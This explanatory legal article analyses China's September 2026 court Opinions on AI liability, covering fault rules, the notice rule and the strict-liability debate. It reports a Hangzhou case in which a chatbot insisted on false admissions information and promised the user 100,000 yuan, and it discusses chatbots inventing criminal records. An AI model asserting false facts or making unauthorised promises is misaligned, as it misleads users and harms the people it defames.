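# Who is liable when AI causes harm: developers, providers and users under China's September 2026 court rules

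## What the Opinions are and the liability law they apply

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued 24 articles of guidance for judges who hear lawsuits about artificial intelligence. The document, Fa Fa (2026) No. 10, is titled *Opinions on Lawfully Trying Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence Disputes* in translation and took effect the same day. The Opinions cover faked faces and voices, false statements by chatbots, copyright, defective products and accidents with self-driving cars, among other matters. In many of these disputes, several parties contributed to one person's loss: those who develop AI, those who provide it to the public and those who use it.

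Suppose a pharmacist, Ms Lin, applies for a job, and the shop's manager types her name into a chatbot app. The chatbot answers that Lin once went to prison for selling counterfeit medicine. This is a hallucination, meaning false content that a generative AI system presents as fact. The manager forwards the answer to a chat group of local shop owners and hires someone else. One company trained the model, a second runs the app, and the manager asked the question and spread the answer. Who has to pay Lin? Her case is imaginary, but Chinese courts have already had a similar real one. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court system's newspaper, 人民法院报, mentions that an AI provider lost a lawsuit over a criminal charge its system had made up.

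### Origin and contents

The court set up a drafting group in 2025. The group reviewed existing policies and statutes, the AI questions that judges most often sent to the courts' internal advice service, rulings in the national case database, and foreign laws and judgments. It then asked local courts, industry representatives, academics and government departments for comments. Court officials made the project public at a briefing on 20 April 2026, which China Daily covered in *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026).

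Before publication, the court's judicial committee, the senior judges who take its most important decisions, reviewed the draft article by article. According to 人民法院报, the committee had the drafters add protection for the names and likenesses of dead people to Article 4, which concerns the much-debated use of AI to "revive" the dead. The review also led to a new Article 20 on crimes committed with AI and a firmer Article 17, under which judges *should* guide the parties in producing their evidence.

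The committee also took a harder line on companies than the published text suggests. In Article 2, the court asks judges for an "inclusive and prudent" attitude and an environment that tolerates failure. Committee members, however, spoke of curbing the profit motive of developers and providers, and insisted that companies could not take the profits without the responsibility. The drafters left out matters they could not agree on, including two major copyright questions, and planned to guide judges through reference cases until a rule was ready.

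The court's official release, 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), divides the articles as follows:

| Part | Articles | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | Guiding ideology and basic principles |
| 2 | 3–11 | Torts (civil wrongs that give a right to compensation), including harm to reputation and privacy, misuse of personal data, unfair treatment of consumers, defective AI products and vehicle accidents |
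| 3 | 12–16 | Intellectual property, open-source software, technology contracts and use of data |
| 4 | 17–20 | Fact-finding, evidence, misuse of AI in litigation, crime |
| 5 | 21–24 | Prevention of disputes, case guidance, cooperation with other authorities and foreign courts |

Lin's claim belongs in Part 2 because a false story about a prison sentence injures her reputation, which is protected as a personality right. Personality rights are those the Civil Code attaches to the person, such as the rights to name, likeness, reputation and privacy.

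### Legal status

The Opinions are a Supreme People's Court document, but they are neither a statute nor a judicial interpretation. Only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can pass a statute. A judicial interpretation sets out how courts must apply a statute and has legal force of its own. The Opinions are easy to mistake for one because the same court issues both kinds of document. Under the court's internal rules, a judicial interpretation must be called an "interpretation", "provisions", "rules", "reply" or "decision", and by convention its number begins with Fa Shi. The Opinions use none of these names, and their number begins with Fa Fa.

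In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Zhao classifies the Opinions as judicial policy. She says they create no new law and guide courts in applying existing laws, but have "significant practical authority".

The difference affects how a judge writes the judgment. The Supreme People's Court's 2009 provisions on citing legal documents require a civil judgment to rest on statutes, judicial interpretations and certain regulations. Judges may use other official documents in their reasoning after checking that they are lawful and valid. The judge in Lin's case would therefore decide under an article of the Civil Code and could use the Opinions to explain why that article leads to this result. A judge who went against the Opinions would not break any statute but would run a good risk of being reversed on appeal.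 The Supreme People's Court is at the top of the appeal system, and Article 22 provides for supervision and model cases to keep lower courts in line.

Lin must base her claim on a statute rather than on the Opinions, but she can cite the Opinions as an argument about what that statute means. If the two conflicted, the statute would prevail. She can probably cite the Opinions even if the chatbot defamed her in 2025, because they only explain how to apply the Civil Code, which has been in force since 2021.

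The court may not have kept entirely to existing law. Under the Civil Code's notice rule, a provider becomes liable if it receives a valid complaint and does not act in time. The legislature wrote this rule for internet services whose users infringe other people's rights, but in Article 7 the court applies it to text that a model generates by itself. The drafters defended this as a justified analogy, 人民法院报 reports. Judges commonly reason by analogy, but this one puts a duty on AI companies that no statute had spelled out for them.

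China had no dedicated AI law in September 2026, which the court gave as a reason for making full use of existing laws. Disputes were already reaching the courts, and judges cannot turn a claimant away because no statute covers the technology, as the Beijing News commentator 程 (2026) pointed out in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*. The nearest thing to an AI statute is one article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. Its first paragraph, as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, but has no rule on who compensates whom.

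China is moving slowly toward a general AI law. In June, *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, treated it as settled that China would go on to draft one. In July the government's planning commission called for faster progress, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所. Bills normally go through three readings in the Standing Committee, which meets about every two months, so China very probably still had no such law in early December 2026.

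### Developer, provider and user

In Article 2, the court asks judges to divide liability reasonably among "developers, providers, users" and others, taking account of how far each can control the risks of different kinds of model (general or specialised, open or closed). Article 3 uses the same three terms, but neither article defines them. The court's summary of the Opinions mentions a definition of an AI *product* but no definitions of the three roles.

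Two of the three have a definition elsewhere. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are regulators' rules from 2023, and their Article 22 covers both:

- A **provider** is an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through a programming interface (a connection by which one company's software calls on another company's model).
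- A **user** is an organisation or individual that uses generative AI services to generate content.

The Interim Measures do not define **developer**. The word ordinarily means whoever builds or trains a model or writes its software. A judge can use the regulators' definitions but does not have to, since they serve an administrative purpose and the court does not list the Interim Measures among the laws on which it bases the Opinions. The Interim Measures also cover only generative AI, whereas the Opinions extend to cars and pricing algorithms.

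One company can hold two of these roles. A firm that trains its own model and runs a chatbot on it is both developer and provider. In Lin's case, two firms share the work. The laboratory that trained the model is its developer, but it also sells access through a programming interface, so under the Interim Measures it counts as a provider too. The app company is a provider to the shop manager and arguably a user of the laboratory's service. It is therefore more useful to ask in which role a defendant did, or failed to do, what Lin complains of than to ask what kind of company it is in general.

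The chatbot is the only participant Lin cannot sue. The Civil Code gives rights and duties to natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and organisations without legal personality such as partnerships. An AI system is none of these, as China's patent office stated in *常见问题解答* (2024), its answers to common questions about AI inventions, and the office concluded that an AI cannot be an inventor. Zhao finds the same premise in the Opinions, where responsibility always falls on the people or entities behind the system.

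A court in Hangzhou applied this premise in a case about a chatbot's promise. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him inaccurate information about one of the campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang then showed it the university's admissions information. The chatbot conceded the error and suggested that he sue, which he did, for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the promise bound nobody. An AI has no legal personality, so it cannot declare an intention to be bound, either for itself or as the company's agent or messenger. The court also did not treat the promise as the company's own.

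This helps victims because no defendant can shift the blame to the AI. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said of copyright cases that nobody escapes liability just because an AI generated the content, according to a report on the press conference, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026). But it can also hurt them, because if no person or company meets the conditions for liability, the victim bears the loss.

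### What a claimant has to prove

Those conditions come from Article 1165 of the Civil Code. Under its first paragraph, a person who infringes another's civil rights or interests through fault and causes harm is liable for that harm. Lawyers usually divide this rule into four elements, and a claim for compensation fails if any is missing.

The first is an **act**, or a failure to act where the law imposes a duty. For the app company, this is running a service that gave the manager false information about Lin, or leaving that information in place. The second is **harm**. Under the Civil Code, reputation is how society regards a person. The manager and the chat group saw the answer about Lin, so it could harm her reputation. If she had typed in her own name and nobody else had seen the answer, it would have frightened her but hardly harmed her reputation.

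**Causation** links the two. If the manager can show that the other candidate would have got the job anyway, Lin's claim for lost wages fails, though her claim for damage to her reputation may still succeed. The last element is **fault**, meaning that the defendant acted intentionally or negligently. This is often the hardest element in AI cases because, as in Lin's case, nobody at the company wrote the sentence or knew of it. Article 3 lists factors for judges to consider when deciding fault, including how autonomous the system was and what the company did to prevent harm.

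One claim described in the court's annual report for 2025 failed on two of the four elements. Dang (2026) reported in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* that the court hearing the case ruled a generative AI service's error was not an infringement, because the developer had exercised due diligence and the plaintiff had suffered no actual harm. The report did not name the case, but the description fits Liang's.

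All this concerns compensation. An order to stop is easier to get because, on the usual reading of the Civil Code, a person whose personality rights are being infringed can, without proving fault, demand that the infringement stop. Lin might therefore win an order that the app stop repeating the story but receive no compensation from the company.

### Three bases of liability

Fault does not play the same part in every claim. The Civil Code has three bases of liability:

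- **Fault liability** (Article 1165, first paragraph): the defendant pays only if the claimant shows intention or negligence.
- **Presumed fault** (Article 1165, second paragraph): the defendant pays unless it proves that it was not at fault.
- **No-fault liability** (Article 1166): the defendant pays whether or not it was at fault.

Presumed fault and no-fault liability apply only where a statute provides for them. For example, companies that handle personal data are presumed to be at fault under the Personal Information Protection Law, and the maker of a defective product is liable under the Civil Code even without fault. In Article 3 of the Opinions, the court confirms that judges also apply fault liability in AI cases unless a statute provides otherwise.

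The choice of liability rule matters most when an AI system has clearly harmed someone but the evidence does not show whether the company was careful. Under fault liability the claimant loses, because she had to prove carelessness. Under presumed fault the company loses, because it had to prove care. Under no-fault liability the company would lose even if it had proved that it was careful, but the claimant must still show, for example, that the product had a defect and that the defect caused her injury.

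The basis of liability depends on the kind of harm and the statute that covers it. The defendant's use of AI does not change the basis by itself. If the app company had misused Lin's medical records, its fault would be presumed. No special statute covers the invented prison sentence, so Lin has to prove fault.

### When several defendants are liable

Suppose Lin wins against both the app company and the manager, who forwarded the story without checking it. The judge puts her loss at 100,000 yuan and finds the manager 70 per cent responsible and the company 30 per cent. What Lin receives depends on which of two systems applies.

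Under **proportionate liability** each defendant owes only its own share, so Lin can collect 70,000 yuan from the manager and 30,000 from the company. If the manager has no money, she recovers only the company's 30,000. Article 1172 of the Civil Code applies this rule when people act separately but their acts combine to cause the same harm. If the judge cannot determine the shares, each defendant pays an equal part, here 50,000 yuan. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, applied Article 1172 to accidents involving driver-assistance systems in 央视新闻's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a state television interview about the Opinions.

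Under **joint and several liability**, Lin may claim the whole 100,000 yuan from either the company or the manager. She would presumably choose the company, which must then pay her in full and can try to recover 70,000 yuan from the manager. If he cannot pay, the company bears that loss instead of Lin.

Article 178 of the Civil Code allows joint and several liability only where a statute or a contract provides for it. Statutes provide for it when people commit a wrong together, for example. Article 1197 also makes an internet service jointly liable with a user if the service knew or should have known that the user was infringing someone's rights and failed to take necessary measures. The user who caused the harm is often anonymous or has little money, while the provider has a registered address and a bank account, so whether liability is joint and several can decide whether an AI lawsuit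 is worth bringing.

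## Fault as the default test and how courts measure it

Lin's claim against the app company depends on whether the company was careless, so the judge needs a test for carelessness. The Supreme People's Court addresses this in Article 3 of the Opinions. The court first tells judges to apply existing statutes correctly, naming the Civil Code, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Product Quality Law and the Road Traffic Safety Law. It then makes fault liability under Article 1165 of the Civil Code the default wherever no law clearly provides otherwise. Because of the word "clearly", a judge should not infer no-fault (strict) liability from a statute's general purpose.

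Most disputes over false statements, bad advice and faked videos therefore depend on whether the defendant was at fault. The Civil Code does not define fault, but Chinese courts generally call a defendant negligent if it could have foreseen the harm and avoided it with the care expected of someone in its position. Judges use the factors in Article 3 to decide whether a defendant was at fault and how serious the fault was. The seriousness affects how much each defendant pays when several share a loss, as the shop manager and the app company did in Lin's case.

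### The factors in Article 3

The court lists six considerations: the setting in which someone uses the AI, the system's autonomy, its transparency, its potential risks and their reach, the preventive measures of developers and providers, and the user's ability to foresee and control the damage. The list ends with "and other factors", so judges may add to it. The court does not say whether each factor makes a finding of fault more or less likely, and for some this is not obvious.

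The setting matters because it determines which mistakes a company should expect. A company that markets a chatbot for tax advice should expect customers to rely on its figures, so a judge will demand more care from it than from a company whose chatbot writes bedtime stories. Sun Haoliang, vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, likewise argues in *规则转译* (2026) that a provider owes more care in high-risk medical and financial uses but is still liable only if it was at fault. The developer of a general model has a better excuse because it cannot know every way others will use it. The setting also affects users' fault, so an accountant who pastes a chatbot's answer into a client's tax return is more at fault than someone who repeats it in casual conversation.

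An AI agent's autonomy can lower its user's fault but count against its provider. If an agent books flights and pays for them without asking, the user has little chance to stop a mistake. The provider can make a similar argument about any single output. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained that a model's answer depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt. As 程 reports, he concluded that providers cannot foresee everything users will type, or predict, review and intercept each answer. But a judge could reasonably excuse the individual mistake and still find the provider careless for letting the agent pay without confirmation.

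The court uses "transparency" to cover both the technology and the information about it. A provider that displays its sources and says plainly where its system is unreliable is less at fault, and a user who ignores the warning may be more at fault. A provider is more at fault if it advertises expert accuracy while knowing that its system makes frequent errors. Fault is harder to determine when nobody, including the developer, can explain an output. Article 3 supports both the developer's argument that it could not have foreseen the error and the victim's argument that a company that cannot explain its system should be more cautious about where it sells it.

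A judge should demand more care from everyone involved when the possible injury is more serious or could affect more people. A chatbot that gives a small town the wrong emergency number can do more harm than one that gives a million people the wrong date for a battle. Reach also matters for users. The shop manager sent the story about Lin to a chat group, and he would have been more at fault if he had posted it to a million followers.

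Preventive measures are likely to decide many cases against developers and providers. The judge considers what the company did to prevent or reduce harm and what was technically possible. A company that left out a safeguard its competitors commonly use will have trouble defending itself, but it is not at fault for failing to do something that is not yet technically possible. The Hangzhou court considered such measures before the Opinions existed, in the case of Liang, who sued over a chatbot's false information about a university campus. It found no fault because the company had displayed prominent warnings about the limits of AI answers and had used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers.

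The court mentions technical possibility but not cost, although almost any system could be safer if its maker spent enough. American lawyers have a formula for weighing cost, which comes from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Chinese judges do not have to use this formula, but they will probably have to make a similar comparison, if only by instinct.

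The last factor is how far the user could foresee and control the damage. Someone who asks for a fake nude picture of a colleague foresees the harm. The shop manager had no reason to expect a story about prison when he typed in Lin's name, but once he had read it, he alone decided whether to forward it.

Li Jian, the head of the intellectual property division, gave a somewhat different list of factors for copyright cases, which Meng reported in *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026). That list includes who supplied the training data, what part each party played in generating the content, the business model, and how much money the party made. Article 3 doesn't mention the last two, but its list is open-ended, so a judge could consider them in a case like Lin's too, though a defendant might fairly object that making money is not evidence of carelessness.

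### An illustration: the wrong dose

Suppose Ms Gao has rheumatoid arthritis and her doctor wants her to take 10 milligrams of methotrexate once a week. Methotrexate is a standard drug for this disease, but taking the weekly dose every day can be fatal. An AI system gives the wrong schedule, "10 milligrams daily". Gao follows it, spends a month in hospital and loses 300,000 yuan.

In one version, Gao asks a general consumer chatbot how to take her tablets. In the other, her doctor asks a specialised prescription-writing tool that a company sells to hospitals, and copies the answer without checking it. In both versions, the company providing the AI built its own model. All the facts and figures are invented.

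| Factor | Consumer chatbot | Clinical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | All-purpose, though many people ask about their health | The company sells it for prescribing |
| Autonomy | Nobody checks the answer before Gao reads it | A doctor has to approve every prescription |
| Transparency | A warning beside the answer says to ask a doctor | The advertising promises doses that follow official guidelines |
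| Risk and reach | Most errors are harmless, but this one can kill; millions of users | Any wrong dose can injure; a few hundred hospitals |
| Measures | Warnings and document retrieval, but no check on drug doses | No comparison with a table of maximum doses, though rival tools have one |
| User's foresight and control | Gao is a layperson, but her packet says "once a week" | The doctor should know the drug and could have looked it up |

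The consumer case could go either way. The company warned its users and took general steps to improve accuracy, much like the company Liang sued, so one judge might find no fault and award Gao nothing. Another might point out that pharmacists have known about this particular mistake for decades. If a filter for the most dangerous drugs costs 50,000 yuan a year, and without it the company can expect one injury like Gao's every two years, the expected loss is 150,000 yuan a year. That is three times the cost of the filter, so a judge who reasons like Hand would find the company negligent for not having one.

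Gao also ignored the packet. Under Article 1173 of the Civil Code, a judge may reduce the defendant's liability if the victim's own fault contributed to the harm. With a reduction of a third, the company would owe her 200,000 yuan. Judges should not make this reduction routinely, since people ask chatbots about medicines precisely because they find the packet confusing. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, the legal scholar Wu (2026) defends the fault standard but argues that providers may not automatically escape or reduce their liability by pointing to the user's conduct, even when that conduct directly caused the harm.

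The company is in a much worse position with the clinical tool. It chose a setting in which dosing errors are the obvious danger, promised accuracy, and omitted a check that its competitors have. The hospital is probably liable too, because Article 1218 of the Civil Code makes it responsible for the fault of its medical staff during treatment. If the judge put the company's share at 60 per cent and the hospital's at 40, they would owe Gao 180,000 and 120,000 yuan. She might not need to prove the company's fault if the tool counted as a defective product.

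In both versions the doctor or the patient could still have caught the error. Liu Ruishuang argues in *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨* (2025) that the traditional rules on medical liability work as long as that is possible. Liu thinks they stop fitting once the AI is so autonomous that it changes who or what causes the injury. In Gao's case, this would be true if the tool had sent prescriptions straight to the pharmacy. Liu wants a statute to impose compliance duties on those who operate medical AI and to set a standard of the "reasonable AI". This standard would appeal to a patient like Gao, because comparing the answer with what a competent system would have said is simpler than reconstructing what the company's engineers should have done two years earlier.

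### The court's case for fault liability

The court's argument has three premises:

1. AI technology and the AI industry are at an early stage.
2. Heavier liability at this stage would discourage innovation.
3. Under the Civil Code, only a statute can make exceptions to fault liability.

Zhao reports the first two as the court's own explanation. 人民法院报 reports that the third comes from the drafters, who told the judicial committee that different uses of AI need different bases of liability according to law, and that this was a "necessary requirement" of implementing the Civil Code.

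The premise that the industry is young is doubtful in financial terms. The same article puts China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 and expects related industries to pass 10 trillion by the end of the current five-year plan in 2030. Some of these companies can easily afford to compensate someone like Ms Gao. The premise is more convincing if it refers to the courts' experience. The drafters mentioned how little judicial practice there was, and a court that has seen few accidents has little basis for deciding which systems are too dangerous to leave under the ordinary rule. Either way, the industry's youth is temporary, while Article 3 has no expiry date. If the default depended heavily on this premise, the court would have to reconsider it as the industry matures.

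**Heavier liability would discourage innovation.** Tsinghua law professor Shen Weixing told CCTV News that the fear of holding back technology was the most disputed point in the drafting. He welcomed the fault standard because companies that have done nothing wrong do not have to pay, so they need not worry that every step might lead to a lawsuit. Cheng (程) adds that strict liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt big companies.

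Supporters of strict liability reply that companies can spread the cost. Suppose a provider has 20 million paying customers and its chatbot causes 100 injuries a year that no reasonable care could have prevented, each costing 300,000 yuan. Full compensation would come to 30 million yuan a year, or 1.50 yuan per customer. Under fault liability, the 100 injured people would each bear a loss of 300,000 yuan. A price rise of 1.50 yuan a year seems unlikely to stop anyone from building chatbots.

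However, the same arithmetic supports 程's point about small developers. To cover one such injury, a start-up with 2,000 customers would have to charge each of them an extra 150 yuan. It could buy insurance, but insurers prefer to cover accidents that happen independently of one another, and a flaw in a widely used model can hurt thousands of people in the same week. So the premise is plausible for small companies but weak for large ones, and Article 3 makes no distinction by size. The court gave no estimate of the effect when it released the Opinions, and the claim that strict liability would deter innovation in China is for now a prediction.

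Fault and strict liability both give a company a reason to install Gao's dose filter, since under either rule it pays for her injury if it does not. Only strict liability also makes the company pay for injuries that happen despite all reasonable care, and it might therefore decide not to offer medical answers at all. Whether that would be a loss depends on how many people the answers help.

**Only a statute can make exceptions to the fault requirement.** This is the strongest premise, because the Supreme People's Court cannot pass a statute. The closest thing to a loophole is Article 1236 of the Civil Code, which makes anyone who carries on a "highly dangerous" operation liable without fault. The articles after it cover activities such as those involving nuclear facilities, aircraft, explosives and high-voltage electricity, and a judge would have to stretch Article 1236 a long way to include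 chatbots.

If the third premise is right, the court had to make fault the default and did not need the other two premises to justify Article 3. The policy reasons matter on other questions, because a judge who worries about innovation may demand fewer safeguards or read "product" narrowly so that fewer victims can use product liability.

The third premise also doesn't settle what the law *should* be. The legislature can add an exception at any time, and it may soon have a chance to do so. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in May 2026 that it was working on "comprehensive legislation", according to *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (Zhang, 2026). Most of the scholarly argument about strict liability is about what such a law should contain.

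### The scholarly dispute over strict liability

*人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, an article about the design of a future AI law, argues that liability should depend on risk instead of following a single default. High-risk AI would carry strict (no-fault) liability, limited-risk AI presumed fault, and low-risk AI ordinary fault. The article supports strict liability for high-risk AI because it would fully compensate victims, distribute the technology's risks more fairly and keep liability law consistent. It also argues that the first to answer for harm from deployed AI should be providers or users, depending on whether the AI is a product or a service, rather than developers.

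Gao's case shows why the proposal is attractive. The clinical tool would presumably count as high-risk, so she would only have to show that its wrong answer injured her. She could not have seen inside the tool to find out what tests the company ran, and she would not need to. The company, unlike Gao, also profits from every prescription the tool helps to write.

Wu distinguishes legal risk from mere danger and argues that calling an activity high-risk cannot by itself justify strict liability. Wu would keep fault as the general rule because it lets a judge look closely at what each party did and can accommodate very different kinds of claim. Wu also opposes extending presumed fault much further. To help victims who cannot see inside the system, Wu proposes transparency duties for companies and procedural rules that make them disclose evidence.

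This works well for victims of careless companies. If the makers of the clinical tool had to hand over their test records, Gao could find out that they never checked doses against a table. But if the records showed that the company was careful, disclosure would not help her and she would be paid nothing. The two sides' real disagreement is over who should bear the loss when everyone took proper care, the injured person or the business that created the risk.

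Xu Rongling, of an internet law institute in Hangzhou, makes a different objection, that risk-based liability confuses administrative law with tort law. *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* (2025) traces this form of liability to the European Union's scheme for regulating AI, in which duties depend on a system's risk level, and finds that Chinese experts' drafts of an AI law tend toward the same approach. Regulators use administrative law to protect the public interest and can sort technologies by risk before anything goes wrong. Tort law compensates a particular person for the violation of a particular right, so Xu thinks the basis of liability should depend on what the defendant harmed, such as someone's body, reputation or personal data. Basing liability on the technology's risk level would override these differences and leave companies unsure what they owe.

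Lin's reputation and Gao's health seem to deserve different treatment, even if the same chatbot harmed both, and a scheme based only on the chatbot would not distinguish them. But Xu also concedes that tort rules cope badly with some AI risks, because the damage can be severe, information is expensive to obtain, and those responsible may well escape a lawsuit. Xu would leave most of these risks to regulators and give tort law only a limited general clause for new ones. A regulator can fine the company that poisoned Gao or order it to fix the tool, but the fine goes to the state, not to Gao.

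Sun defends the line the court drew, arguing that AI in a physical object, such as a self-driving car, belongs under product liability because it acts directly on people's bodies. Generative AI mostly produces information, which does not physically injure anyone by itself, so Sun considers fault the right basis for liability even for a medical chatbot. Sun also thinks that excessive liability would suppress innovation and that neither product liability nor fault would suit all AI.

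Sun's distinction depends on a person coming between the AI's answer and the injury. It fits Lin's case well, since the story can't hurt her unless a reader believes it. It fits Gao's case less well, since Gao did what people ordinarily do with medical advice. It fails if a hospital connects the same software to an infusion pump, because the output then sets the dose directly. Sun would presumably then treat the pump and its software as a product, so connecting them could change liability from fault to no-fault even though the model and its error stayed the same. The risk-based proposal avoids this oddity, but it requires someone to decide which systems are high-risk.

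On balance, the court was right about existing law, and Wu and Xu are right that a risk label is too crude to decide every claim. The case for a statutory exception is strongest where AI causes serious bodily injury and the company can insure against it, and weak where a small developer's chatbot gets a biography wrong.

### Factors without weights

Even people who accept fault liability can object that Article 3 leaves unclear what fault requires. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University who otherwise praises the Opinions, writes in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) that the rules are still not workable enough on the standard for finding fault or on the limits of exemption for open and closed models.

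The consumer version of Gao's case supports his argument. The court does not rank or weight the factors, so one judge can give the most weight to the warnings and award nothing, while another gives the most weight to the danger of the drug and awards 200,000 yuan. Both can cite Article 3 without misreading it. The uncertainty also undermines the court's wish to encourage innovation, because a company that cannot predict its liability may decide not to offer a useful product, just as it would under strict liability. It might even prefer strict liability, because an insurer can price that from the number of accidents alone.

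A defender of the court can say that fault has always been judged this way. Nobody can list in advance everything a careful driver or surgeon should do, and the Civil Code itself contains lists of factors without weights. Article 998, on liability for violating most personality rights, requires judges to consider the parties' occupations, the reach of the act, the degree of fault and several other factors. Fixed weights would also become outdated. A safeguard that was experimental in 2024 may be routine in 2026, and the phrase about technical possibility lets courts raise the standard without a new document.

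The court's more practical answer is case guidance. In Article 22 it calls for full use of the national case database so that judges apply the law more uniformly, as 人民法院报 notes, and Sun expects a series of typical cases to fill in the rules. Over time, lawyers could often guess each party's share of liability before going to court, as they already can for road accidents. Under the database's rules, judges must search it for similar cases and take them into account, but may not cite a case as the legal basis of a judgment.

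Case guidance will take years to develop, however, and it will have gaps. A database includes only disputes that reach judgment, and a company with a weak defence has good reason to settle with someone like Ms Gao before a court explains what it did wrong. Judges also need to state which of the six factors decided the outcome, because later judges can't compare cases if a judgment only lists all six and announces a result. Fang expects courts will eventually need more detailed rules for separate fields such as generative AI and self-driving cars, which seems likely, since a dose filter and an emergency brake have little in common.

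## Providers that ignore complaints about harmful output

It is much easier to prove that a company ignored a complaint about its chatbot than to prove that it was careless when it built the chatbot. Under Article 7 of the court's Opinions, people like Ms Lin, the pharmacist whom a chatbot falsely described as a convicted criminal, can rely on an ignored complaint. The first half of the article covers content that the AI makes up by itself, like the story about Lin, and the second half covers harmful content that users maliciously induce an AI to produce.

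### The rule step by step

In the text that 最高人民法院 published, a provider is liable under the first half of Article 7 if:

1. its generative AI automatically generates content that infringes someone's right to reputation, right to privacy or another personality right;
2. the rights holder, meaning the person whose right the content infringes, notifies the provider; and
3. the provider fails to take necessary measures in time, such as stopping the infringing output.

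The provider must then compensate the rights holder for "the harm caused".

The word "automatically" needs explaining, because chatbots rarely write anything without a prompt. Cheng Xiao (2026), a law professor at Tsinghua University, borrows a series of example prompts from American scholars in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, an article on defamation by generative AI. A user could ask a chatbot what it knows about a man named Brian Lee, or what crimes Lee has committed. If the chatbot invents a robbery in reply, it has made a false statement of fact that the user did not ask for. A user could also request a story in which Lee robs someone. The result is fiction, and the AI company has not defamed Lee even if the user later passes the story off as true. It is harder to classify a request for facts to support the claim that Lee committed a robbery on a certain night. The user may sincerely believe the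 claim or may want material to use against Lee, and a judge would have to find out which before deciding which half of Article 7 applies. The shop manager only typed in Lin's name, so that case belongs in the first half.

The content must also infringe a right, and many errors do not. Cheng Xiao points out that a chatbot that calls a full professor an associate professor has made a mistake but has not damaged anyone's reputation. The professor can ask for a correction under Article 46 of the Personal Information Protection Law but has no claim for defamation. At least one other person must also have read the content, as the manager did in Lin's case. This rules out many claims, since people often discover such stories by asking a chatbot about themselves. Cheng Xiao would make an exception for people so prominent that others are likely to get the same answer.

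Article 7 covers only personality rights, so a novelist whose plot appears in a chatbot's answer needs the copyright rules. The Civil Code gives companies a right to reputation too, so a firm that a chatbot wrongly calls bankrupt could use the article. The article also covers "other personality rights", which under the Civil Code include life and health, so a provider might argue that it is not liable for wrong medical advice until someone complains. That would be a poor reading, because Ms Gao, who took a weekly drug every day on an AI's advice, could not have complained before it made her ill, and the advice infringed nobody's rights until she followed it.

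The false answer by itself does not make the provider liable under Article 7. If Lin complains and the company stops the story in time, she has no claim under the article, however much the story has already harmed her. She may still have another claim, since the court does not say that a provider is liable *only* after a notice. She could try to prove ordinary fault under Article 1165 of the Civil Code. The court's judicial committee also left the red flag rule available, under which a provider that should have known of an infringement is liable without a complaint.

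### What a valid notice contains

A notice must include the rights holder's true identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement. The court took both requirements from Article 1195 of the Civil Code, where they serve to keep out anonymous and baseless complaints.

Lin has to show what the chatbot wrote. In a complaint to a website, she could give the page's address, but a chatbot's answer has no address and may never appear again in the same words. Xu Wei (2024) of the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law proposes in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用* that conversation records and screenshots can identify the content instead. The screenshot should include the question and the date, since the provider will want to reproduce the answer.

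Lin also has to show that the story is probably false. She needs only "preliminary" evidence, which is less than a court would need for a judgment. The Chinese police issue certificates of no criminal record, and one of these with a copy of her identity card should be enough. It is usually difficult to prove that something never happened, however. Someone whom a chatbot accuses of cruelty to his ex-wife has no such certificate, and it is unclear what he should send.

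Xu Wei would let people other than the rights holder send the notice. The court was stricter and mentioned only notice by the rights holder, although a lawyer can presumably write on the holder's behalf. A friend's complaint would not trigger Article 7, but it could help show that the provider already knew about the problem.

Article 7 does not specify where to send the notice. The regulators' Interim Measures require a provider to set up a convenient channel for complaints and publish its response time, and a careful claimant would use that channel. In the Nanjing case about an invented prison sentence, the lawyer Li Xiaoliang sent Baidu a lawyer's letter and also complained through its advertising hotline and a Beijing government hotline, according to 法治网's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026). Under Article 7, the letter would be the safest of these to rely on, because a call to an advertising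 hotline leaves little proof of what evidence the caller supplied.

### The platform rule and why the court extended it

Article 1195 applies to websites that host other people's posts. Suppose a former colleague writes on a forum that Lin went to prison. Lin can notify the forum, which must promptly forward her notice to the colleague and take measures that suit the evidence and the type of service, such as deleting the post. If the forum is too slow, it is jointly and severally liable with the colleague for the *enlarged part* of the harm, meaning the harm that a prompt response would have prevented. Under Article 1196, the colleague can declare that the post is lawful, and the forum must then lift its measures unless Lin goes to court or to the authorities within a reasonable time. Anyone who sends a mistaken notice must pay for the damage it causes.

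These rules don't exactly fit content that a chatbot makes up, because Article 1195 begins with a user who commits the infringement. 人民法院报 reports that the drafters justified the analogy by saying that infringement by generative AI closely resembles traditional online infringement in the parties involved, the values at stake and the context.

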